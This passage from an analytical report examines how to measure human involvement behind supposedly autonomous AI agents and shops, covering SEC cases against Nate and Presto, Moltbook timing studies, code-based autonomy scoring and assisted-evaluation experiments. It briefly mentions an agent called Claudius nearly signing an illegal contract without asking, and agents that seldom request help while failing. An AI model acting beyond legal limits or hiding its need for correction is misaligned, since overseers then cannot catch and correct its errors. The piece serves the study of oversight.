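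Investors who tried the app could be misled too. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to complete test purchases. He also allegedly gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses, so that workers could promptly process any orders those investors placed later. A test is therefore much more informative if the company doesn't know who is testing. A journalist's visit to an AI-run shop is likewise less informative if it is by appointment, since staff can fix problems beforehand.

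In autumn 2021, Nate began using bots, which are simpler programs that can only buy from websites they have been trained on. According to the SEC, the app then completed a significant portion of orders without manual processing for the first time. Prosecutors cite the bots against Saniger because he had told investors that Nate didn't use them. But an order completed by a bot takes no more human work than one completed by advanced AI, so the share of Nate's orders that people processed probably fell that autumn, even if its claims about AI were still false.

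In June 2022, the technology news site The Information published an article casting doubt on Nate's use of AI. According to Quinn Emanuel's summary of the charges, Saniger then said people handled only payment risk, data labelling, training and a few "edge cases". Nate failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023.

Saniger pleaded not guilty and was free on a $250,000 bond that let him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Quinn Emanuel reported that, as of 11 June 2026, pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September and the court had set a conference for 5 November. The law firm describes the case as the first over AI claims to proceed towards trial instead of settling.

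### Presto Automation

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at fast-food drive-throughs. The company settled with the SEC in January 2025. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) contains findings rather than allegations, but Presto neither admitted nor denied them, and no court ruled on them.

In Presto's own version of the system, software turned the customer's speech into text. A worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and the software then read a confirmation to the customer. The SEC found that the original version, which Presto began deploying in September 2022, needed a person to enter every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023, still needed a person for about 70% of orders.

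Yet Presto told investors that the system eliminated "human order taking" and had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. The rate counted only interventions by the restaurant's staff, so an order could still count as free of intervention if a worker abroad had typed it in. This figure is useful to a restaurant because it shows how often its own employees have to stop what they are doing. But Presto also called it the "automated order completion" rate, which suggests that nobody else was involved. An AI-run shop could produce a similarly misleading figure if it counted help from on-site staff but not from the engineers who supervise the agent remotely.

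In October 2022, a Presto executive warned colleagues against the term "automation rate" because it implied "no supervision which isn't true". In January 2023, another objected that Presto was telling investors about accuracy above 95% without disclosing that the AI was doing "NONE of the work". These messages are strong evidence because the executives wrote them for each other, before the company had to defend its figures in public.

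Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* reports that Presto was still advertising a rate of over 95% in August 2023. The company corrected its account in stages after learning that the SEC was investigating.

| Date in 2023 | What Presto told the public |
|---|---|
| August | The system takes over 95% of orders "without any human intervention" |
| 11 October | Workers outside the restaurant enter, review and correct orders |
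| 17 November | Over 70% of orders need one of these workers |
| 14 December | The 70% applies only to the few pilot locations, and the figure is 100% at most others |

The November figure was misleading too, because it presented Presto's best technology as typical. In December, Presto also disclosed that its non-intervention rate averaged 85% across restaurants using its own technology, so the 95% claim had been too high for most of them, even by the company's narrow definition.

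Presto's next chief executive argued that the workers had been stepping in too often, "artificially repressing the efficiency of the AI" (Restaurant Business, *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*). He may be right about the advanced version, since cautious test drivers similarly raised California's disengagement counts. But the SEC found that the original version could not process orders without people.

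Presto used another company's technology at its largest customer's restaurants. The SEC found that Presto's executives knew people supported this system "to some extent" but did not know in detail how much. Presto published the supplier's rates without checking them independently. The owner of an AI-run business could be equally unaware if the business's agent buys, for example, a bookkeeping service advertised as automated. The owner could log every intervention by their own team and still miss the work of the supplier's bookkeepers.

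### Amazon and Builder.ai

Reporters can't compel a company to hand over its records, so they depend on what insiders are willing to tell them. They can still report on hidden workers before prosecutors bring charges. The Information published its report on Nate in 2022, nearly three years before the indictment (Fortune, 2025). But without the records, it is harder to settle a dispute about how much of the work people did.

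Amazon's Just Walk Out lets shoppers take goods and leave without going through a checkout. In May 2023, The Information reported that over 1,000 people in India had been working on the system for Amazon in mid-2022. Their work included labelling images and videos to train it and double-checking some transactions. The system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 20 to 50, according to a passage from the report quoted by Retail Insight Network. Tabla notes that the figure came from an unnamed source and that an Amazon spokesperson disputed it.

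Amazon replied that its staff mainly labelled and annotated shopping data to improve the system. *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* quotes the company calling it "erroneous" to say that the technology relied on "human reviewers watching from afar". Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review* reports that Amazon also conceded that staff may check "a small minority of shopping visits" when the system cannot determine with confidence what someone took.

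The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon was denying that people watched shoppers remotely, which is how many people retold the story when it went viral about a year after publication. The Information complained that these retellings distorted its reporting. Amazon also gave no number or date for its "small minority", whereas the 700 reviews refer to May 2022, so both could be accurate if the system had improved in the meantime. However, *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* reports that Amazon had been unable to improve it as quickly as expected.

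Some outlets also changed what the number meant. The source's figure was 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, but Tabla and Outsource Accelerator describe 700 out of every 1,000 sales as needing a human check. Some large baskets could have needed several reviews each, so people may have checked well under 70% of purchases even if the source was right.

Amazon's distinction between labelling and reviewing matters because only reviewing replaces the system's decision on a live order. Labelling an old video helps the system with future purchases, while deciding whether a shopper took one yogurt or two determines that shopper's bill. But the same worker could do both, and a correction to one bill could later serve as training data, so Amazon and its critics could classify the same hour of work differently. Records of how many bills waited for a person, and how many a person changed, would help resolve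 the disagreement, but Amazon has not published them.

Reporters can also exaggerate the human role, as many did with Builder.ai. This London company, once valued at $1.5 billion, offered to build apps with the help of an AI assistant named Natasha. After the company filed for bankruptcy in 2025, International Business Times' *AI Startup Backed by Microsoft Revealed to Be 700 Indian Employees* reported that Builder.ai's AI was hundreds of workers pretending to be chatbots. Tech.co's *AI Chatbot Turns Out to Be 700 Engineers in India* made much the same claim.

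The evidence contradicts the claim that Builder.ai faked its AI with 700 engineers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* draws on interviews with several former engineers at the company and reports that the claim is untrue. The newsletter's author, Gergely Orosz, had repeated the story and published a correction within a week in *The Pulse #137* (Orosz, 2025). Former engineers may want to defend their own work, but they knew the product first-hand. The number of outlets that made the claim is weaker evidence than it seems, because they could be repeating each other. International Business Times, for instance, attributed the claim to the Times of India.

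Builder.ai's other problems probably made it easier to believe the story that its engineers posed as a chatbot. According to Tech.co, the company told investors that it had generated $220 million when the real figure was $50 million. That discrepancy is serious, but neither it nor the size of the workforce is evidence for the story. A software company can openly employ 700 engineers, and their number doesn't show what share of the code they write or whether customers think a machine wrote it.

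### What legal disclosure can and cannot reach

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, has pursued companies that sell business opportunities with an AI label. One is Ascend Ecom, a target of the FTC's Operation AI Comply, launched in September 2024. State of AI, a website that tracks enforcement, lists Ascend among several "get-rich-quick schemes" in which the AI label was "decoration". Buyers of such schemes hope to own a profitable business, so this case is closer to AI-run shops than the Nate and Presto cases are. But the website notes that regulators' cases are about deception over what the AI can do. The FTC could therefore show that a seller's promises were false without establishing how much work people did.

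Some SEC cases have the same limitation, because a legal case is likely to reveal the human share of the work only when that share is what made a company's statement false. In 2024, the investment adviser Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty over claims that it used AI to predict successful companies. The law firm Quinn Emanuel writes that the SEC faulted Delphia for lacking the capabilities it advertised, and mentions no hidden workforce.

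An investigation can produce a much better record than a voluntary account. Presto's case produced a human-entry rate for each version of its technology, the definition behind the misleading rate, and executives' private objections to it. Anthropic and Andon Labs have published nothing comparable. For Andon Market, a comparable record would include the messages in which staff discussed the employee's lateness before they raised it with Luna. Those messages could show whether people had already decided to dismiss the employee, which can't be determined from the company's own write-up.

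Legal documents are selective too. The SEC wrote its complaint against Saniger to win a case, so it had little reason to include messages that might help him. His defence can challenge that selection at trial, but a settlement such as Presto's leaves the regulator's version largely unchallenged.

These powers cover only some of the companies that exaggerate their autonomy. The laws in the Nate and Presto cases prohibit misleading investors about facts that matter to their decisions, but they don't require every business to report how many hours people spend helping its software. Presto had to make regular public filings because its shares traded on a stock exchange, but a privately held start-up usually doesn't have to. Unless investigators suspect a false statement, they have little reason to ask for a company's internal messages.

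Most publicity about AI-run businesses gives them no such reason. Anthropic disclosed that its agents needed a lot of human help, so a headline calling its shop fully autonomous is not a false statement by Anthropic. Andon Labs itself claims that it has no human "decision-makers", but this would be harder to disprove than Saniger's claim of 93% to 97%, because people can disagree about what counts as a decision.

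The law may discourage owners from publishing useful figures. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take particular care with "concrete, verifiable metrics". The advice is sensible, but an owner could follow it by calling a shop "AI-run" and never publishing a checkable count of human interventions.

Legal cases also come late. The SEC sued Saniger six years after the earliest statements cited in its complaint and more than two years after Nate closed. Because investigators look for serious deception, the companies they expose are probably more deceptive than average. Nate's alleged automation rate of zero therefore doesn't show how much work people do at a typical AI-run business.

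## What timing, code and usage records can show

Investigators could read Nate's and Presto's internal messages, but most outsiders have only the traces an agent leaves. Researchers have tried to infer how much people contribute from when agents post, the code that controls them, and logs of how people use them. They studied a social network, a software toolkit and a coding assistant rather than shops, but an AI-run shop leaves similar traces.

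### Posting times on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style social network where only AI agents may post. It opened in late January 2026 and drew worldwide press attention when agents seemed to debate their own consciousness and start a religion about crustaceans. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used posting times to test whether people were behind this behavior.

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that wakes an agent at set intervals to work through a checklist. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at fairly even intervals. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which makes the gaps uneven.

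Li measured unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical gap is from the mean. If an agent leaves gaps of 4, 4.2, 3.8 and 4 hours, the mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.14 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.04. For gaps of 0.1, 6, 0.2 and 12 hours, the mean is about 4.6 hours and the standard deviation is about 4.9 hours, so the coefficient is about 1.07.

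Li classed accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous. The sample covered 226,938 posts and 55,932 accounts over 14 days, but only 9,838 accounts had the minimum of five posts that Li required. Li classed 15.3% of these as autonomous, 29.9% as ambiguous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The method couldn't classify the other 82% of accounts, so those it classed as human-influenced make up only about 10% of the whole sample.

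Li also traced six viral themes to the first account that posted on each, and found that none of these accounts was clearly autonomous. Li judged that people had probably started four of them. One of the four, hostility towards humans, began with an account in the ambiguous range. Li included it because such posts were only about a seventh as common after Moltbook shut down for a few days and restarted.

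Li had no list of posts that people had definitely prompted, so that shutdown is also the main check on the method. Moltbook went offline on 31 January after a security breach, and owners later had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li puts the shutdown at 44 hours, although the paper's start and end times are about 68 hours apart. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that the human-influenced accounts returned first, as expected if irregular timing is a sign of human influence.

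This check is weaker than it looks because every owner had to reconnect their agent. An early return shows that the owner was paying attention, but not that they were dictating posts. Elsewhere in the paper, Li gives the opposite account, in which scheduled agents resumed posting before people did.

The shutdown may also have made accounts that posted both before and after it look more irregular than they were. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown. If the shutdown stayed in the data, an agent that posted exactly every four hours for ten days, apart from one 44-hour interruption, would have a coefficient of about 1.1, and Li would class it as human-influenced.

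Li's other comparisons did not support the method. Timing had no significant association with the content of posts, such as promotional language, or with the owners' Twitter accounts. Li takes this to mean that each signal captures a different aspect of human involvement. That may be right, but the timing method still lacks independent confirmation. Li also warns that errors may remain, because the work took less than three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools.

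### Irregular machines and regular people

*Autoreflection* (2026), a study of three Moltbook agents, argues that regular timing can establish that a machine is posting, but that irregular timing is only weak evidence of a person. An agent's timing may be irregular because it replies to a mention, hits a request limit, decides not to post, or stops when its owner closes a laptop. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that owners can also restrict OpenClaw's check-ins to certain hours.

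These innocent causes can change the result completely. Nobody prompts the agent in any of the invented cases below.

| What the unattended agent does | Coefficient | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| Posts every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| Wakes every four hours and posts half the time, at random | 0.7 | Ambiguous |
| Posts every four hours for two days, then every half hour for five days | 1.1 | Human-influenced |
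| Posts every half hour from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. each day | 2.6 | Human-influenced |
| Publishes ten posts two seconds apart, once an hour | 3.0 | Human-influenced |

The switch from four hours to half an hour is realistic. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook made this change to its standard instructions on 5 February, during the period Li studied. An agent that followed the old instructions and then the new ones could look as if a person had interfered with it.

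Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. They examined the 100 most active accounts still running near the end, and counted a coefficient of 0.7 or more as irregular. Ninety-nine met that threshold, but they also acted too fast to be people typing. Their median gaps were under four minutes, and the busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Across all 100 accounts, about a quarter of the gaps were shorter than a second. The pattern suggests scripts that send a batch of messages and then pause.

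The two studies measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Li left out comments and gaps of less than a second, while Zerhoudi and colleagues included both and looked only at very busy accounts. But they found high coefficients in the most obviously automatic accounts on the site, so a high coefficient can't be taken as a sign of human prompting.

Speed doesn't show that no people were involved either. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments collected by 5 February, and had posted almost all of theirs that day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes this to a coordinated bot farm. A person presumably decided to flood the site with comments, even though nobody typed them individually.

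Regular timing can also hide human input. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a study in which researchers woke their own Moltbook agents every 20 minutes for a week. The researchers also wrote the seven-step checklist that the agents followed, and restarted some failed sessions by hand. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners' configuration files can specify what an agent believes, how it writes and which topics it takes up. Regular posting therefore shows that a schedule started the agent, but not who decided what it would say.

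Instructions can have large effects on how agents behave. Zerhoudi and colleagues used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to recover 41 dated copies of Moltbook's instruction files, and compared the agents' behaviour before and after six changes. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, they took 88% fewer actions that day on average. When it told agents not to post just because some time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect until Moltbook made upvoting a step in the checklist.

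These comparisons have no control group, and Moltbook sometimes changed several instructions at once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Researchers could still apply the method to a shop whose owner saved dated copies of its prompt.

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that no public record can show whether an agent chose to write a particular post, because its owner could have privately told it to write the same words at the same time. Better statistical analysis of timing would not remove this difficulty.

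Timing records can give some evidence that an agent acted without waiting for a person, but only when it responds to an event nobody could have foreseen. If the agent responds faster than a person could write and send an instruction, it probably wasn't waiting for one. A slow response doesn't show whether a person was involved. For example, if a supplier suddenly withdrew a product and a shop's agent took it off the website five seconds later, nobody would have had time to order the change. However, a person could have written a general rule months earlier telling the agent to remove withdrawn products.

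Li is more optimistic, arguing that the right tools can solve the attribution problem. The two positions are partly compatible, because Li classifies accounts over many posts while *Behind the Prompt* concerns single posts. But Li had no known cases to check the classifications against, and even a claim about thousands of accounts needs some to show how often the classification is wrong.

Timing is harder to interpret for a shop than for Moltbook, because customers, deliveries and opening hours make an agent's work irregular whether or not anyone is steering it. Timing could still help with scheduled tasks. If a shop's agent checked its stock at 2 a.m. every night for three months, a person probably wasn't starting each check. But the timing wouldn't show who chose the suppliers or approved the orders that followed.

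### Reading the agent's code

An agent's code can show where its owner has built in a human decision. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) developed a way to score this without running the agent, which saves money and avoids the risk of the agent doing harm during a test. They looked at orchestration code, which passes messages between the model, its tools and people. Their examples all used AutoGen, a free toolkit for building agents.

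They divide autonomy into impact (what the agent could affect) and oversight (how people can watch and direct it). The agent's actions and environment determine impact, and the other features in the table determine oversight.

| Feature | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Uses preset tools | Runs any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Works in a container that protects the host computer | Has access to both the internet and the host computer |
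| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Order is flexible, with a limit on rounds | No limit on rounds |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Most of these scores describe power or transparency rather than how much of the work people do. An agent that can run any code is more powerful than one with a few preset tools, but people may help both equally often. A dashboard lets people watch the agent, but having one doesn't show that they contributed anything.

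The "human in the loop" score is the most relevant to an AI-run business. In AutoGen, it depends mainly on one setting, which a developer can set to "always", "terminate" or "never". With "always", the agent asks for input after every step, but if the developer has also set up an automatic reply, the agent may carry on after a delay without approval. The person then has only a chance to object, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An inspector has to read both settings to tell whether the agent needs approval to continue.

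In a pilot, three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications and found that seven never consulted the user, two always did and one fell in between. Eight could run any code they wrote, and all ten offered at least logs. The sample was small, and the researchers had picked popular or otherwise significant projects, none of which was a shop. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of how often businesses leave people out.

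Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the scorers agreed, where 0 means they agreed no more than chance would predict and 1 means they agreed perfectly. Kappa was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for the human in the loop, but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools outside AutoGen.

Scorers can agree on a score that isn't meaningful. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each had one agent that consulted a person and others that worked without one. The scorers gave Dream Team the most autonomous grade and GraphRAG the least, although their scoring guide puts mixed cases in the middle. Grading each agent separately would have avoided this inconsistency. A business needs an autonomy profile for the same reason.

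Code inspection could work well for a shop if the owner allowed it. It might resolve the conflicting accounts of whether Claudius could pay for its own orders. An inspector could check whether the Wall Street Journal's version had a payment tool, and whether its $80 spending limit was in the code or only in the prompt. A limit in the code would stop the agent from overspending, but the agent might ignore or forget a limit in the prompt, as Luna forgot its staff handbook.

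An inspector can't calculate a gate rate from code alone, because they would also need the number of decisions that reached each gate. Staff can also rescue an agent through an ordinary Slack message, which leaves no trace in the code. Prompt edits would be easier to find if the owner kept a version history, which records each change to a program with its date and author. Many software teams already keep one, so an owner may be able to publish a dated list of edits with little extra work.

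### What Anthropic's usage records show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of how much independence people give agents. Much of it concerns Claude Code, the company's programming agent, because Anthropic can follow its sessions from start to finish. Anthropic measured how long Claude worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user.

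The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined or because people returned from holiday to more narrowly defined work.

Turn length resembles neglect time, which ends when performance drops, but a turn can end because the work is done. A faster model may also appear less autonomous because it finishes the same work sooner. For these reasons, Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect measure of autonomy.

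Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

As users gained experience, they removed approval gates but intervened more often, an increase the gate rate alone would not show. Anthropic attributes this to a shift from checking every action to watching for trouble. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more help.

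Users interrupt Claude for different reasons, and not always to rescue it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of such stops). A shop's log would be more useful if it recorded such reasons, because giving an opinion on a customer's question is different from having to cancel an order.

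Anthropic also reports that interventions by its own staff fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The company's reports on its office shop, which was running at the time, don't include a similar count of interventions.

The fall in interventions per session is encouraging evidence that Claude needed less help. The models improved, but staff may also have learned to write better instructions or divided their work into shorter sessions, and a count per session can't separate these causes. A shop doesn't have sessions, so its owner could count interventions per hundred consequential decisions instead.

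Anthropic also sampled almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 73% had a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude classified the actions, and manual checks showed that it sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound. But it acknowledges that the true share could be higher, because a customer's staff might review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them.

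One group of actions was agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, with an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. It would have similar trouble recognising an AI-run shop, because it usually can't link separate requests from one of its customers into a continuous record. The shop's owner could link them much more easily than the company that supplies the model.

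### Who made the decisions

A log of prompts can make an agent look more independent than it is. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each prompt led to about ten actions by Claude. Someone who counted only actions might conclude that Claude made most of the decisions.

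Anthropic had a model read Claude sessions, list the meaningful decisions in each and attribute every decision to Claude or the user. It separated planning decisions, about what to do and when the work is finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

Researchers could use the same method on the messages between a shop's agent and its staff. Choosing to open a second location would count as planning, and choosing a delivery firm would count as execution. This would test Andon Labs' claim that its ventures have no human "decision-makers" much better than counting messages would. In the dismissal at Andon Market, for example, people sent few messages, but those few changed Luna's recommendation.

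More skilled people also got longer runs of work from each instruction. Users whom the model rated as experts got about 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices. A long run without help can therefore reflect a person's skill in giving instructions as well as the agent's independence. If an experienced shopkeeper wrote one careful instruction that kept an agent busy for a week, the log would show very little human input, even though the week's success might depend on that instruction.

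These attributions depend on a model's judgement, and Anthropic says such classifications are hard to validate because sessions can be too long and complex for people to label reliably. The study also leaves out sessions that ran without a user present, which are the most like an unattended shop. Programming is also unusual because people can often test code before they use it, whereas a shopkeeper may not discover a bad order until the goods arrive.

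The table shows which of the seven kinds of human input each record could reveal if researchers applied these methods to a shop. It assumes they can see the owner's code and complete usage logs, but only public information about timing.

| Human input | Timing | Code | Usage records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and financial set-up | No | Only limits written into the code | No |
| Physical work | No | No | Only requests for it |
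| Approval gates | No | Where they are, but not how people use them | Approvals and refusals |
| Rescues and corrections | Weak hints from uneven gaps | No | Those made through the system |
| Changes to prompts and tools | Only if behaviour shifts visibly | Yes, with a version history | Only if the log saves each version |
| Steering by customers and staff | Weak hints from uneven gaps | No | Written messages |
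| Choosing what to publish | No | No | No |

Usage records cover the most human input, but people can easily give input that isn't logged. A log of Luna's messages, for example, would leave out the reported "offline" conversations with the late employee and any staff discussion about what to tell Luna. These would be recorded only if the people involved wrote them down.

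## Experiments that vary how much help an agent gets

A log can record that a person corrected an agent, but not what would have happened if the person had stayed silent. When a colleague at Anthropic pointed out that the onion contract was illegal, Claudius might have been about to sign it, or it might have dropped the idea an hour later for another reason. An experiment can help by running the same tasks with help and without it. The difference is a counterfactual measure of human input:

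human contribution = success rate with help − success rate without help

The number of times staff intervene doesn't measure how much they contribute. Suppose a shop's agent handles 95 of 100 orders acceptably when staff may step in, and 70 when they may not. Staff help then raises the success rate by 25 percentage points. If staff stepped in on 40 orders, some of those interventions were probably unnecessary. If they stepped in only five times, some of their corrections probably improved later orders too.

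### Assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind for assigning their five autonomy levels. In an "assisted evaluation", a user stands by while the agent works through a set of test tasks, and records all the help they give. The user can be a person or another AI model. The evaluator sets a pass mark, T, such as completing 90% of the tasks, and then follows three steps:

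1. The agent attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches T, it gets level 5.
2. If it falls short, the evaluator repeats the tasks with more help in each round. The user starts by approving or rejecting actions, as at level 4. If that isn't enough, they add the advice of a level 3 consultant, and so on down the scale until the agent reaches T.
3. The evaluator reads the record of the successful round and chooses the level that best describes the help.

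The grade reflects the least help the agent needs to do the work, whereas a log records whatever help people gave. The procedure can take many rounds, with five needed for an agent at level 1, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects. The agent then gets less help in the next round if it passes and more if it fails.

### How much a little help can change

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent working alone, people working alone, and the two together. Its browser extension displays the agent's next action on a website and carries it out after at most five seconds unless the person objects. The person can also pause the agent, take some steps and hand the task back. Three of the researchers acted as the user in 27 tasks on test versions of websites such as shops and forums.

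An agent running on GPT-4o completed 48% of the tasks alone and 95% with a person's help. The person took an average of 1.1 of the 7.5 steps in each task, or 15%. That share understates how much the agent depended on the person, since it completed only about half as many tasks alone. It also leaves out the work of watching the agent's proposals to know when to object.

When the agent was removed instead, people working alone completed 89% of the tasks, so the agent added only 6 points, although it saved them about nine steps per task. The person's 47 points and the agent's 6 don't add up to 95 because either could have completed many of the tasks without the other. A counterfactual measure can therefore show how much the help added, but it can't divide the credit for a result into shares.

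Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 4% alone and 81% when working with a person, who took nearly half of the steps. People working without the model scored higher than people working with it.

In an assisted evaluation, the GPT-4o agent would earn level 5 if T were 45%, but would need a person's help to pass if T were 90%.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) reports a similar test of a Microsoft system on 162 questions that can require web research, reading files or writing code. AI models played the helper, which could comment on the agent's plan, respond when the agent asked for help, and supply an answer if the agent gave none. The agent got 30.3% of the questions right alone and 51.9% with a helper that had a human-written plan for each question.

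The agent asked that helper for help in only 10% of the tasks. The gain of about 22 points is more than twice that share, so much of it probably came from the helper's comments on the plan and from the 18% of tasks in which the helper supplied the final answer. A log of requests for help would not record either of these. When the helper ran on a stronger model but had no plans, the agent got 42.6% right, which suggests that knowing the task mattered more than general ability.

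*Magentic-UI* describes these gains as a lower bound, because a real person can step in at any time. But the gains could also be too high, since few shop owners have a written solution to the problem they face, and the helper with the plans sometimes gave away the answer.

In a larger test, *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran 397 tasks at set levels of human participation, again with a model playing the person. The table shows how GPT-4.1 did alone and with an equal partner.

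| Type of task | Success alone | Success with a partner | Partner's share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 13.3% | 66.7% | 19.9% |
| Bargaining | 7.4% | 33.3% | 51.5% |
| Coding | 39.1% | 52.2% | 32.2% |
| Retail service | 34.0% | 42.6% | 25.7% |
| Telecom service | 2.0% | 9.0% | 32.1% |
| Airline service | 16.1% | 9.7% | 24.3% |

The partner took the smallest share of steps in research, where the help improved results most. In airline service, the partner took a slightly larger share and the result was worse, though only by two of 31 tasks, which may be chance. In bargaining, changing only how the simulated partner behaved moved the success rate by up to 63 points, while the partner's share of the steps changed by at most four.

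The retail result should be interpreted carefully because the "person" in it is the customer. An agent that can't ask customers what they want is bound to struggle, and owners wouldn't count customers' answers as outside help. A test of an AI-run shop should therefore let customers talk to the agent in every condition and vary only the help from the owner's team.

More help can also do harm. On coding and research tasks, Wu and colleagues tried a more active partner who volunteered information at a fixed point. The agent solved 27 tasks that it had failed with the equal partner, but failed 13 that it had solved. The researchers attributed these failures to help that came too early or distracted the agent. The net gain of 14 tasks understates the partner's influence, so an evaluator should report newly solved and newly failed tasks separately.

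Step counts miss much of the human help partly because people often help by telling the agent something. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked people to recall the most serious difficulty in each task they had done with agents. Across 588 difficulties, human intervention moved the work forward in 76% of cases, and agents recovered by themselves in 23%. People mostly supplied context, clarified what they wanted, diagnosed the problem or changed the method. They took over the work in only 0.7% of cases. Because these results rely on memory rather than an experiment, they can't show how many tasks would have failed without help. But they are consistent with the onion contract, where a colleague's one-sentence warning would count as a single step.

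### Help that the agent doesn't request

Feng and colleagues want their evaluation to measure how much involvement an agent *requests*. This works only if the agent asks for help when it needs it. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tested that by comparing two kinds of help in VSCode, a code editor. In one condition, a human expert watched and took over after serious errors. In the other, the expert acted only when the agent asked. The table gives the success rates on the harder tasks.

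| Model | Alone | Expert may take over | Agent may ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% |

With GPT-5, the expert took over about three times per task, for a total of 47.5 seconds per task. When help came only if the agent asked for it, the agent asked about once every three tasks. All six percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so there were probably just 15 tasks, but the gap is large and appears with both models.

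An agent that rarely asks for help can look independent while it is failing. Claudius did not ask whether its onion contract was legal, so a count of its requests would leave out the help it got anyway. Evaluators need to let people step in unasked, as they do in real shops.

They could also vary the amount of help gradually. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) varied how many times an agent in a crafting game had to fail before it asked a person for help. Allowing more failures saved human time but made success less likely, especially on a hard task. On that task, human time stopped falling at about 50 to 60 seconds, roughly the time a person needed to find and correct the gap in the agent's knowledge. A similar curve for a shop would show how much help the owner could withdraw before results got worse.

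Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025. Current agents would probably complete more of the tasks alone, so the sizes of the gains are out of date. The mismatch between the number of human steps and the size of the gain is more likely to last, because one fact supplied at the right moment can still change everything an agent does afterwards.

### Help built in beforehand

People can also help before the agent starts, by improving its scaffolding. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation measured how much this can matter on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The foundation's paper, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, compares two harnesses, meaning the software that connects a model to the test. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that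 OpenAI designed for its models to preserve their private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the fairest comparison is between scores in the same row of this table.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
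|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The model was the same throughout, so the large gaps come from people's choices about the software around it. A log of interventions during the games would not include those choices. The gap also varies from 36 to 81 points, so even a well-measured benefit from scaffolding may not carry over to an agent with different settings.

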